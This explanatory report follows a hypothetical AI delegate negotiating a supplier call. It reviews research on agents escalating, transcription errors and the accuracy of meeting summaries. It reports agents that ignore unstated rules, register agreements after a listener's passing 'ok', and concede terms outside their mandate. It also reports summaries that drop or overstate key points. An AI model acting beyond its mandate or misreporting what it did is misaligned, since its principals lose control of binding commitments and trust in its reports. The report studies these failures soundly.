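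Errors like this are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Estimates that were close on average could still be far off for particular groups of decisions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

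The models also differed in how cautious they were when the researchers told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once that figure passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to do so only above about 91%. If the delegate's maker changed the underlying model, the manager might get far more or far fewer messages, even though her mandate was the same.

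Telling a model how bad a wrong decision is compared with escalating helps if the model also reasons about the comparison. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly between acting and escalating 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A small Qwen model that they trained on worked examples of the calculation became almost perfect. But each decision came with a figure for how accurate the prediction was likely to be, and a delegate won't be given a figure for how likely the manager is to refuse. When the researchers removed the figure, the trained model made one up and its accuracy fell to about 84%.

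*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent keep a running estimate of its chance of success and hand over when that chance falls too low. This would suit a conversation, where the odds change with each remark. However, the agent hands over to a stronger model rather than to a person, and in simulations the method fails when the agent's confidence is badly calibrated.

The burden of asking is also hard to quantify. *Value of Information* (2026) applies much the same rule but assigns the same penalty to every question, and acknowledges that modelling the real burden on a person is an unsolved problem. The tenth message in half an hour will annoy the manager more than the first, and a message will disrupt her more while she is presenting than while she is listening. Older research on interruptions, which Gulati and colleagues cite, also found that an interruption's effect on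 people's work depends on its timing.

*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI "co-host" that helps people take part more equally in video meetings. Users preferred that it ask before stepping in rather than act on its own, and they found the questions minimally distracting. But they were already in the meeting, so they knew what each question was about. The manager would have to switch her attention from one conversation to another.

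The rule also omits the option of leaving the clause open without asking her. Suppose this costs $1,000, because it requires a follow-up call and the supplier is less generous on price in the meantime. That is still much cheaper than guessing. Asking costs $500 whether or not she replies, and saves the $1,000 only if she replies in time, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a timely reply is above 50%. If her calendar shows that she is giving a presentation, the delegate should probably leave the clause open and send an update.

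### How often agents ask when they should

All of this assumes that the delegate knows it has a decision to make. The results of Trinh and colleagues suggest that it often won't. Every task in their test was impossible to pass without resolving all the gaps, and these are the results for the database tasks, where "solved" means at least one success in three attempts:

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
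|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |

The models could do the work but didn't find out what they needed to know. Even the best of them wasted nearly half its questions. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

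*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in October on a problem closer to the manager's. It used 48 computer tasks and, in one version of each, left out the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. The agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but obeyed the missing rules in only 4.7% of runs. No run both finished the task and obeyed the rules.

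The agents seldom asked about missing rules, which is more worrying than the unsurprising fact that they broke them. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised their success rate on these tasks from zero to only 3.2%. How often agents asked also depended on the software around the model. Averaged over all the kinds of missing or ambiguous information, agents running on NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, while those on the other three programs asked in roughly one run in ten. One of those three was OpenClaw, whose plugin can speak in Google Meet calls. The liability clause is a missing rule of this sort. A delegate that behaved like these agents would finish the call and report that the parties had agreed terms, without recognizing that it had made a concession.

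When agents ask questions, they tend to ask late. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a way to ask questions and observed 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In a 45-minute call, the halfway point is about minute 22, and by then the delegate may have made several other agreements that depend on a wrong guess.

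*Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of agents doing data analysis, suggests that rewording the manager's mandate would have limited effect on this problem. When the instructions encouraged questions, the agents asked more of them even when the task was clear, often about style or things they had already been told. When the instructions discouraged questions, the agents often silently picked an interpretation and carried on. A delegate told "Only disturb me if it's essential" could therefore concede a clause without asking her. She also can't count on the delegate to be more careful when more is at stake, because *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents working on computer systems barely responded to how much damage an action could do.

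Training seems more promising. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions about real gaps, and it got better at asking and at finishing tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and in about 84% of cases it judged correctly whether it needed to ask. But those instructions were vague from the start, while the manager's mandate is clear about price and delivery and turns out to be incomplete only when the supplier raises something it doesn't cover.

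Until delegates are better at this, she could leave less to their judgment. She could write a mandate that lets the delegate agree only to listed items and requires it to answer anything else with a holding reply and a message to her. The delegate would then have to check whether liability is on the list, which is easier than estimating how she would feel about it. It would also send more holding replies, which would make the supplier more impatient. The delegate could still mistakenly treat the clause as part of the delivery terms, but saying "we can probably live with that" would then plainly breach her instructions, and she could recognize the breach if she found it in the transcript.

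## What a transcript keeps and what it loses

The manager can find that breach only if the transcript contains the right words. Software chose every word by estimating what someone most likely said, but an ordinary transcript puts a name beside each line, leaves no gaps, and doesn't show her which estimates were uncertain.

### From sound to named speakers

Older speech recognition systems used separate models to match audio to speech sounds, match those sounds to written characters, and work out which words and sentences the characters were likely to form. Most current systems use a single model trained on years' worth of recorded speech. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that both kinds of system look for the most probable words that fit the sounds. Their mistakes can therefore read like ordinary English. In the paper's test,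 "any sort of music or radio" became "any sort of music already".

In a meeting, the software also has to work out who spoke when, which engineers call diarization. It groups stretches of audio that seem to come from the same voice, and some systems separate overlapping voices before recognizing the words. Each group then needs a name. A meeting platform that receives each person's audio separately can use the account name, although two people sharing a laptop may then appear as one. Software that records everyone through a single microphone has to identify people by their voices alone. Many AI notetakers create a "voiceprint" of each speaker, according to ABC News, and privacy advocates worry that companies do this without consent.

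The delegate's own lines should be more reliable. In a common design, a language model writes the reply and a synthesizer reads it aloud, so the software already has the text. But if the supplier interrupts, that text may include words the delegate never spoke.

### How one missing word can reverse the meaning

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. Someone first writes out what people really said, then counts the words the software replaced (substitutions, S), missed (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). N is the number of words people spoke:

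word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the supplier says, "We will not accept liability for losses from late deliveries", and the software misses "not". In a call of 6,500 words, that mistake adds only about 0.015 percentage points to the error rate, but in the transcript the supplier accepts liability. Missing "from" instead would raise the error rate by the same amount without misleading anyone.

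Researchers have proposed measures that take account of meaning. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades each error by whether it affects only the wording, how people understand the remark, or the outcome, such as a decision. It gives the example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty". The manager would learn more about her transcript from a measure like this, but Harrington and colleagues point out that developers often report only overall error rates.

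### Accents, microphones and crosstalk

The top systems on a popular public leaderboard get about 4.4% of words wrong, according to Harrington and colleagues. The best one gets around 2% wrong when people read aloud and 5% to 12% when they speak spontaneously.

The researchers' own test used five-minute extracts from recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, each wearing a microphone in a quiet room. Even so, errors made up around 10% of the transcripts, and most substitutions changed the meaning. The researchers themselves couldn't make out 69 stretches of speech. The software wrote something for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

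*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) compares accents using role-played customer calls in 14 varieties of English, with each speaker recorded on a separate channel. *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) tests office meetings of three to seven people, recorded with either one distant microphone or an array of seven. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) compiles 33 hours of harder material, including meetings, dinner parties and conversations in cars, mostly in Chinese and English.

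| Recording | Lowest error rate of any system tested | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer calls, Australian accent | 4.7% | Beck and colleagues |
| Customer calls, Scottish accent | 11.1% | Beck and colleagues |
| Office meetings, seven microphones | 14.5% | Tawara and colleagues |
| Office meetings, one microphone | 23.2% | Tawara and colleagues |
| Mixed conversations | 22.5% | He and colleagues |

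The office-meeting rates also count words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors. With one microphone, the other three systems had error rates between 35.8% and 54.4%. The manager can expect rates closer to the first two rows if everyone on the supplier call wears a headset, and closer to the office-meeting rates if the supplier's team sits around one laptop.

Crosstalk causes many transcription errors. In Tawara and colleagues' office meetings, about 90% of the errors came from segments where it occurred. In a study by He and colleagues, heavy overlap raised recognition errors by 27 to 39 percentage points, depending on the system. The systems detected that someone was speaking during most of the overlapping speech, but attributed only 31% to 63% of it to the right person.

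When two people speak at once, the software captures one voice better than the other. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a commercial system that deletes nearly 40% of the words in overlapping speech and recovers only about 18% of what the second voice says. The developers found a way to reduce these errors but didn't adopt it, partly because only about 3% of their meeting audio contains overlap, so the fix would barely change the error rate for a whole meeting. That reasoning makes sense for an average, but a supplier who objects while the delegate is still talking may well be the second voice, and most of the objection could be missing from the transcript.

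Transcripts are also less reliable for prices. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) tested three voice agents that negotiate freight rates. They played recorded lines from a pretend trucking company to each agent in 77 calls. Two of the agents turned speech into text before a language model read it, and they got 5% to 6% of all words wrong but about 13% of money amounts. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in audio directly, and got 1.5% of words and 2.9% of amounts wrong. All the lines came from one speaker, so the error rates could be quite different for other voices.

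An error of this kind can change the deal as well as the record. If the supplier offers 15% off and the delegate's software transcribes it as 50%, the delegate will answer the wrong offer. The manager would then want the text the delegate worked from, to explain its answer, and a second transcript made from the audio by a better recognizer, which would be more likely to have the supplier's actual words. With a model like GPT-Live, even the first transcript may not explain the answer, because it arrives separately and may not match what the model took in.

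### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition can also invent text. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips of speech through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these fabrications were harmful, for example because they described violence. The clips came from recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, and Whisper fabricated text more often when speakers paused for longer.

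Pauses cause trouble because part of Whisper works like a language model. When the audio provides little information, that part continues with plausible text. Later versions still do this. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips containing only background room noise. Newer recognizers from other developers have the same problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them produced text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files.

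Training a model to output nothing for non-speech audio can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the phrases people actually said, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on clips in which a synthetic voice spoke the phrases that Whisper tends to produce in error. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for nearly half of a larger set of real recordings without voices.

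Fabrication also happens while people are talking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had annotators check seven recognizers on recordings of earnings calls. Each recognizer invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips. These rates are far higher than a user should expect, because *HALAS* used the clips on which the recognizers disagreed most. The invented words are more worrying for a negotiator, since all seven recognizers made up "okay" and "yeah", and six made up "yes". If one of those words appeared after the delegate proposed a price, the supplier would seem to have accepted.

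### What a perfect transcript would still leave out

Suppose every word in the manager's transcript is right, and the supplier answers "Fine" when the delegate proposes a delivery date. The manager can't tell whether the supplier sounded pleased or fed up, or waited four seconds before answering. Time stamps could show the pause, but Harrington and colleagues saw several errors in their software's timings, and a question mark in the middle of a sentence. A misplaced question mark could turn "So that's agreed" from a statement into a question.

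Hesitations often disappear too. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research showing that sounds such as "um" make up 5% to 10% of spontaneous speech and that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words. Tawara and colleagues note that systems based on language models often tidy what people said. They consider fillers less important when another program will summarize the text, which is reasonable for most meetings. But in a negotiation, "we could, um, probably do March" is a weaker promise than "we could probably do March", and the manager would plan her production differently if she heard the "um".

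A transcript doesn't capture gestures. If the supplier's lawyer shakes her head, the transcript will contain only whatever her colleague says next. It also omits what was on a shared screen, and "let's change this to that" means nothing without the document. Participants may have typed the important figure in the meeting's chat, which a transcript of the audio won't include. And if someone starts the recording after the greetings, the manager won't know that the supplier began by complaining about last month's late payment.

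A video recording would preserve much of this, though it takes even longer to review than a transcript. It also wouldn't necessarily explain the delegate's behavior, because it can show things the delegate couldn't perceive, such as a shaken head when the delegate receives only audio.

### What an action log adds

A delegate can send a file, look up a price, message the principal or record a deal in the company's purchasing system without leaving a trace in the conversation. The software running the delegate records these steps as they happen in a timestamped list called an action log. To be useful to the principal, the log should also store the instructions in force at each moment and the text or audio that the delegate received.

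In the freight test, the agents could act only through four tools. One checked each price before the agent offered it and rejected anything above 21,000 pesos, a ceiling the agent didn't know. The others recorded an approved form of compensation other than money, registered an agreement, or ended the call without a deal. A tool log would show every price the agent tried to offer, including rejected prices it never said aloud.

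It would also reveal a serious mistake, in which an agent takes a listener's "ok" as consent. People often say "ok" while someone else is talking to show that they are listening. When the pretend trucking company did this, two of the three agents sometimes took it as consent, and 3 of 15 calls with one and 2 of 15 with the other ended in a registered agreement. The agent using GPT-Live never made this mistake. Speech recognizers tend to lose short words spoken over another voice, so the "ok" might not appear in the transcript. The principal could then find an agreement in the log with nothing before it that looked like acceptance.

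For the supplier call, the log would show that the mandate in force at minute 31 covered price and delivery, that the delegate sent the manager no message about liability, and that it registered no agreement on the clause. The manager would then know that the concession existed only in the spoken words "we can probably live with that". If she had sent new instructions at minute 36, the log would also show that the delegate hadn't received them when it said this.

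### When people object to the record

The law may prevent the manager from getting a transcript at all. Some US states, including California and Illinois, require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording. AI notetakers often rely on the host's permission alone, which the lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti calls legally precarious in those states, according to UC Today. Plaintiffs in a class action say the transcription company Otter.ai recorded them without their consent. Otter argues that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. A federal court in California has let claims under wiretapping and biometric privacy laws go ahead, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*. That decision doesn't mean Otter broke those laws.

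The safest course is to tell everyone about the notetaker and get their consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*. The manager's delegate would have to do this before the discussion began. If the supplier refused, a human colleague could stop recording and rely on memory, but an AI delegate can't answer without processing what the supplier says. Whether that processing counts as recording could depend on how the software works and which state's law applies, so the manager's company should settle the question before sending a delegate.

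Even with everyone's consent, a lawyer may advise against keeping AI notes. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* warns that sharing the notes with an outside service could end lawyer-client confidentiality, and that the software also keeps jokes, mistakes and offhand remarks that an opponent could demand in a lawsuit. Courts disagree on whether people must hand over material they created with AI. One lawyer wants board minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like". An absent principal needs nearly the opposite, a record that keeps the offhand remarks, because one of them may be the thing she has to know.

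People can protect themselves by saying less. ABC News describes a compromise: run the notetaker for part of a meeting and switch it off for delicate topics. The absent person would then get a good record of only the less delicate topics. Switching off a delegate would also leave the manager with nobody in the meeting, so a wary supplier might keep its real concerns to itself instead. The evidence that people hold back comes mostly from what individual lawyers say they do, and it doesn't show how much people hold back in ordinary business calls.

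A transcript may not be enough to settle a dispute in court. In *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*, a hotel franchisee accused its franchisor of withholding money in breach of a court order. The judge told the two sides to meet and narrow their differences. After they met on Microsoft Teams, the franchisee submitted "transcripts" generated by Otter.ai, which it said contained admissions by the franchisor. The franchisor's lawyer replied that the recording was illegal because he had not consented to it.

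Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause* reports that a federal judge in the Eastern District of California did not rely on Otter transcripts in an April 24, 2026 ruling. The judge concluded that both sides were generally unfamiliar with how Otter worked and whether its record was accurate. The franchisee still persuaded the court that the franchisor had failed to release $406,958. The order suggests that the manager should be able to explain how her software made the record and show that the disputed passage is accurate, although it doesn't establish that courts will reject every AI transcript.

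The best way to show this is to keep the audio, if the law and the other participants allow it. But Harrington and colleagues cite experiments in which reading a transcript influenced what people later heard in a recording. If people disagree about whether the supplier said "not", someone who hasn't read the transcript should listen to minute 31 first.

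## How accurate AI meeting summaries are and how this is measured

On most evenings, the manager will read only the summary, so what she learns about the call depends on what the software kept and how it worded it.

### From transcript to summary

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole transcript and ask for a summary. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models this way with the prompt "Summarize the above conversation". In a single pass, the model has to choose what matters, connect remarks that may be twenty minutes apart, and turn first-person speech into a third-person account.

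Each of these steps can introduce an error. In the supplier call, the model might treat the objection to the liability clause as a detail and leave it out. It might misread "that" in "we can probably live with that" as referring to the delivery dates. Or it might interpret the exchange correctly but write "the buyer accepted the change", which is firmer than what the delegate said.

Earlier models couldn't process a whole meeting transcript at once, so software split it into chunks and summarized each one. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) used this method with GPT-3.5. If one chunk ended with the supplier's objection and the next began with the delegate's concession, the second chunk wouldn't show what the delegate had conceded. Current models can process a 45-minute call at once, but some newer systems still work in stages so that they can establish the facts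 before writing the summary.

A summary also has to be short. Meetings in the AMI corpus average about 6,000 words, close to the length of the supplier call, and the human-written summaries that Kirstein and colleagues used for comparison average about 70 words, enough for four or five sentences. A summary that short leaves out nearly everything people said, so an omission counts as an error only if the reader needed the missing information.

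### Faithfulness and coverage

Researchers usually measure a summary's accuracy with two ratios. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's statements that the transcript supports:

faithfulness = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

Coverage, which Zhou and colleagues call completeness, is the share of the important points in the transcript that the summary contains:

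coverage = important points the summary contains / all important points in the transcript

A faithfulness score doesn't reflect omissions, because it covers only what the summary contains. If the manager's summary were only "The two sides discussed price", its faithfulness would be 100%.

Suppose instead that her software writes a much fuller summary, which correctly states eight of the call's ten important points. It leaves out the delegate's concession on liability and an ordinary point, that the supplier's warehouse closes for a week in August. Its faithfulness is 8/8, or 100%, and its coverage is 8/10, or 80%. She still doesn't know about the concession, even though both scores look respectable.

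Weighting the points by importance reveals the problem. If the concession has a weight of 5 and the nine other points have a weight of 1 each, the total weight is 14, and the summary contains 8 of it:

weighted coverage = 8 / (9 × 1 + 5) = 8/14 = 57%

A summary that kept the concession and left out two ordinary points would also have a plain coverage of 80%, but its weighted coverage would be 12/14, or 86%.

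Models are inconsistent at choosing the weights without guidance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) had two advanced models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. Their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18). A different pair of models reached 0.66 using a written rubric. The manager could write her own simple rubric, with rules such as "anything the delegate promises outside its mandate has a weight of 5".

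Coverage also depends on how finely the checker divides the source into points. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that extracted an average of about 14 to 22 claims from the same articles, and warns that a checker with fewer, broader claims may give the same summary a higher score. Finer division can also raise the score. If a checker split the agreement on price into the unit price, the discount and the payment date, and the manager's summary contained all three, its score would rise from 8/10 to 10/12, or 83%.

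A summary can also mention a point but omit an important detail. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, describe how they test summaries for Cisco's Webex. In their example, a committee approves an extension through June 2026. A summary that mentions the approval but not the date counts as covering the point, so they score separately how much detail it keeps. If they measured only coverage, "The parties discussed the liability clause" could count as covering what was said at minute 31.

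### Ten kinds of error

A single faithfulness score doesn't show what went wrong. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) sort the errors in conversation summaries into ten types. They had people check 192 summaries for each type, then tested how well language models could find the same errors. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

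| Error type | What it might look like in the supplier call | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | The supplier's price cut comes before the concession that prompted it | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Missed turn | The supplier's objection is absent | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Wrong speaker | The delegate proposes dropping the clause | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Assumed identity | The supplier's negotiator becomes "he" without evidence | Not tested | Not tested |
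| Distorted viewpoint | "The factory is full until March", with no sign that this is the supplier's claim | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong linking | The March date belongs to a different order | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Changed meaning | "Probably" disappears from the delegate's reply | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Invented conversation | The supplier thanks the buyer for being flexible | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Invented explanation | The supplier objected "because of past lawsuits" | 72.9% | 73.2% |
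| Missed detail | A discount appears without its expiry date | Not tested | Not tested |

Both models did little better than chance on changes of meaning, which include exaggerations and questions rewritten as statements. These errors are among the most worrying for the manager, because turning "we can probably live with that" into "the buyer accepted" changes only a few words and leaves a plausible sentence. Fox and colleagues found a similar change in notes written by clinicians, where "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

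Ramnath and colleagues accept that a distorted viewpoint in a summary may not matter when little is at stake. In a negotiation, though, the supplier may have reason to exaggerate how busy its factory is. If the summary reports that claim as fact, the manager may accept a late delivery date that she would otherwise have challenged. This error appeared in 20.8% of the summaries.

At least one turn was missing from 29.7% of the summaries, most often from the middle of the conversation. Invented remarks and explanations tended to come at the end of the summary, where the model often added a closing comment. A manager with only a minute to check could therefore start with the last sentence.

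Unlike business meetings, the conversations were written chats of four to twenty turns between one person and an AI assistant, and an older model, Llama 3.3, summarized them. A call with six speakers offers more chances to attribute a remark to the wrong person. The models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may detect errors better. Ramnath and colleagues found that giving the models the list of error types only slightly raised their accuracy at spotting fabrications in general, from 66.1% to 67.2% for GPT-5 and from 65.4% to 68.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

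### Is omission now the commoner failure?

In the clearest human count of errors, Kirstein and colleagues had four graduate students check five models' summaries of 35 meetings. The students found missing information in 97% of GPT-3.5's summaries, fabrication in 14%, statements linked to the wrong person in 9% and unsupported conclusions in 3%. The last three errors together affected at most about a quarter of the summaries. The other four models also omitted information more often than they invented it.

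The 97% is high partly because the students had to say whether a summary left out crucial information or gave too little detail about an important point, and a short summary of a long meeting will nearly always do one or the other. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

More recent models still omit much more than they fabricate, according to Zhou and colleagues. On 300 meetings, GPT-4o's summaries contained 36.5% of the key facts, and 97.6% of their statements were faithful. With GPT-5, those figures rose to 80.7% and 98.2%.

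These percentages have different denominators, so counts are easier to compare. The meetings had about 20 key facts each, so GPT-5 missed around four per meeting. Across the whole benchmark, which also included interviews, screenplays and other conversations, summaries averaged about 22 statements. A fabrication rate of 1.8% would produce one unsupported statement for every two or three summaries of that length. GPT-5's meeting summaries may well have been longer, but even a 60-statement summary would contain only about one fabrication.

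A language model did this scoring, so the figures depend on how well it matched human judgment. When checked against human labels, it was very good at deciding whether a summary contained a key fact and somewhat less good at deciding whether the conversation supported a statement (87% balanced accuracy). It could have missed some fabrications, but it would have had to miss most of them for fabrications to be as common as omissions.

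Zhong and colleagues report nearly the opposite pattern. On 113 meetings and press briefings, GPT-5.1 covered 94.2% of the important points, but only 55.3% of its statements counted as accurate.

| Study and model | What was missing | What lacked support |
|---|---|---|
| Kirstein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Important information in 97% of summaries | A fabrication in 14% of summaries |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o | 63.5% of key facts | 2.4% of statements |
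| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 | 19.3% of key facts | 1.8% of statements |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 5.8% of reference points | 44.7% of statements |

Most of this conflict probably comes from how the Webex test defines accuracy. It compares a summary with a list of points that two other models extracted from the meeting, not with the transcript, so a true statement can count as inaccurate if the list doesn't include it. Accuracy was lowest, at 42%, for White House press briefings, where the summaries made about 1.4 claims for every point on the list. It was 70% for internal company meetings, where people had reviewed the lists. Even there, 30% of statements had no support in the lists, and the test can't show how many of them were false.

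*DIAL-SUMMER* found that fabrications and omissions were about equally common under strict definitions, with some kind of fabrication in 70.3% of its summaries and a missing detail of any kind in 73.4%. However, its chats were short, which gave the model less to leave out. In medicine, where AI systems write notes from recorded consultations, Fox and colleagues cite three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

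Omissions are probably more common than fabrications in summaries of long meetings, although the best recent evidence comes from automatic scoring, and the size of the gap depends on what counts as important. Fabrications can still do serious harm. Two of the three commercial products that Fox and colleagues audited produced notes that recorded a physical examination, even though the consultations took place by telephone.

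A principal who wants fewer omissions could choose a model that reasons before it answers. When summarizing meetings, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 included 53.9% of the key facts, compared with 34.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. Its faithfulness was slightly lower (97.0% versus 97.9%). Greater coverage can also mean more to read. More than a third of the sentences in GPT-5's meeting summaries contained none of the key facts.

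### How recent models compare with people

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who didn't know the source of each summary ranked the human version above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries for coherence.

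Those differences may explain why some earlier studies concluded that models summarized as well as people. When a reader gives a single overall rating, smooth writing can make up for missing information. This is a particular risk for the manager because she didn't hear the call, so she can judge how well the summary reads but not what it leaves out.

None of the five datasets consisted of meetings, and the published human summaries used for comparison set a high standard. The manager's realistic alternative to an AI summary may be a tired colleague's hurried notes from the supplier call, which might be much worse than those summaries, so the comparison provides little evidence about which would serve the manager better. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written about consultations, and every one differed from its transcript in at least one material way, though clinicians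 can have good reasons to leave a detail out.

### Choosing the facts before writing

Since a model that does everything at once can lose facts without leaving a trace, one remedy is to make it write them down first. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, describe a system called FRAME that works in four stages:

1. A language model extracts facts from the transcript. Each one is a single claim with just enough context to make sense on its own. The model then checks the facts against the transcript, removes unsupported ones and adds any important ones it missed.
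2. It labels each fact as a decision, action item, insight or piece of context, and scores its relevance from 1 to 10. Decisions get 9 or 10, and minor background gets 1 to 3. It keeps about 40% of the facts and merges those that overlap.
3. It arranges the facts into an outline, with decisions and other facts that score at least 8 as the main points.
4. It turns the outline into prose using only the extracted facts. A reviewing model then checks the draft for errors and can send it back for revision.

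If the concession is missing from the summary, a principal could check FRAME's intermediate list of facts to find out why. If the concession is listed with a relevance score of 4, the system extracted it but rated its importance too low. If it isn't listed, the system failed to extract it.

The researchers tested FRAME on a sample of 50 English meetings, some real and some simulated. They used MESA, in which a language model uses a five-point scale to grade how badly each kind of error damages a summary. Lower scores are better. They report that, compared with GPT-4o working alone, FRAME lowered the median scores for both fabrication and omission from 3 to 1 on the real meetings and from 4 to 1 on the simulated ones.

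Keeping the stages separate seems to matter. When the researchers merged all the steps, or just two of them, into one prompt, the omission score rose to 4. Checking the extracted facts made no measurable difference with GPT-4o, because only 8 of 150 facts needed correcting.

FRAME did worse on ROUGE, an older measure that counts words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. On the real meetings, it scored 22.9, compared with 37.7 for GPT-4o alone. This is weak evidence against FRAME, because a fabricated sentence can share many words with a good summary. In their 2024 study, Kirstein and colleagues compared common automatic measures with types of error and found that in about a third of the pairings, the score either didn't respond to the error or was better when the error was present.

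FRAME's first-stage prompt would worry the purchasing manager, however, because it tells the model to filter out hedged statements, such as "Maybe we should...", along with fillers like "OK". This is sensible for a design meeting, where people suggest many ideas and drop most of them. But "we can probably live with that" is also a hedged statement, so FRAME might discard the most important sentence in the supplier call before scoring its relevance.

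The final review can also remove useful information. In one example from the paper, the draft attributes a suggestion about sensitivity analyses to "Professor D", but the revised summary says only that such analyses "were proposed". The revision is shorter and still faithful, but someone who missed the meeting can no longer tell whose idea it was. If the same thing happened to the liability clause, the manager might read that "a change to clause 14 was accepted" without learning that her own delegate had accepted it.

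### Why automatic judges miss omissions

Companies can't pay people to check every summary, so they often use another language model as a judge. It reads the transcript and the summary, then gives a score or lists problems. These judges are much better at finding false statements than at finding omissions.

Fox and colleagues used 500 pairs of medical notes to compare how well judges detect missing facts and how well they detect added or altered ones. In each pair, one note was sound and the other had a single error of one of these kinds. The eight versions of a judge they tested gave the flawed note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

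In practice, a judge sees only one note and has nothing to compare it with. When asked whether a note was both faithful and complete, a judge rejected about 40% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of those without any. Changing the wording, taking several votes or using software to optimize the prompt didn't solve the problem. The researchers think omissions are hard to detect because, unlike false statements, they give a model no text to check.

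Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one worked better than asking it whether anything was missing, but this method still missed most omissions. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which did everything in one prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

This may also explain why GPT-5 was so good at finding missed turns in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Ramnath and colleagues asked about each turn separately, so the model always had specific text to look for. A tool for the purchasing manager could do the same with everything her delegate said. For example, it would take "we can probably live with that", work out what "that" meant, and search the summary for it.

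Such a tool could still fail if the summary mentioned the concession indirectly. Both methods that Fox and colleagues developed struggled when a fact was missing but a passing reference to it remained elsewhere in the note. If the manager's summary ended with "Supplier to redraft clause 14", a checker might mark the concession as present, even though the summary never explained why the clause was changing.

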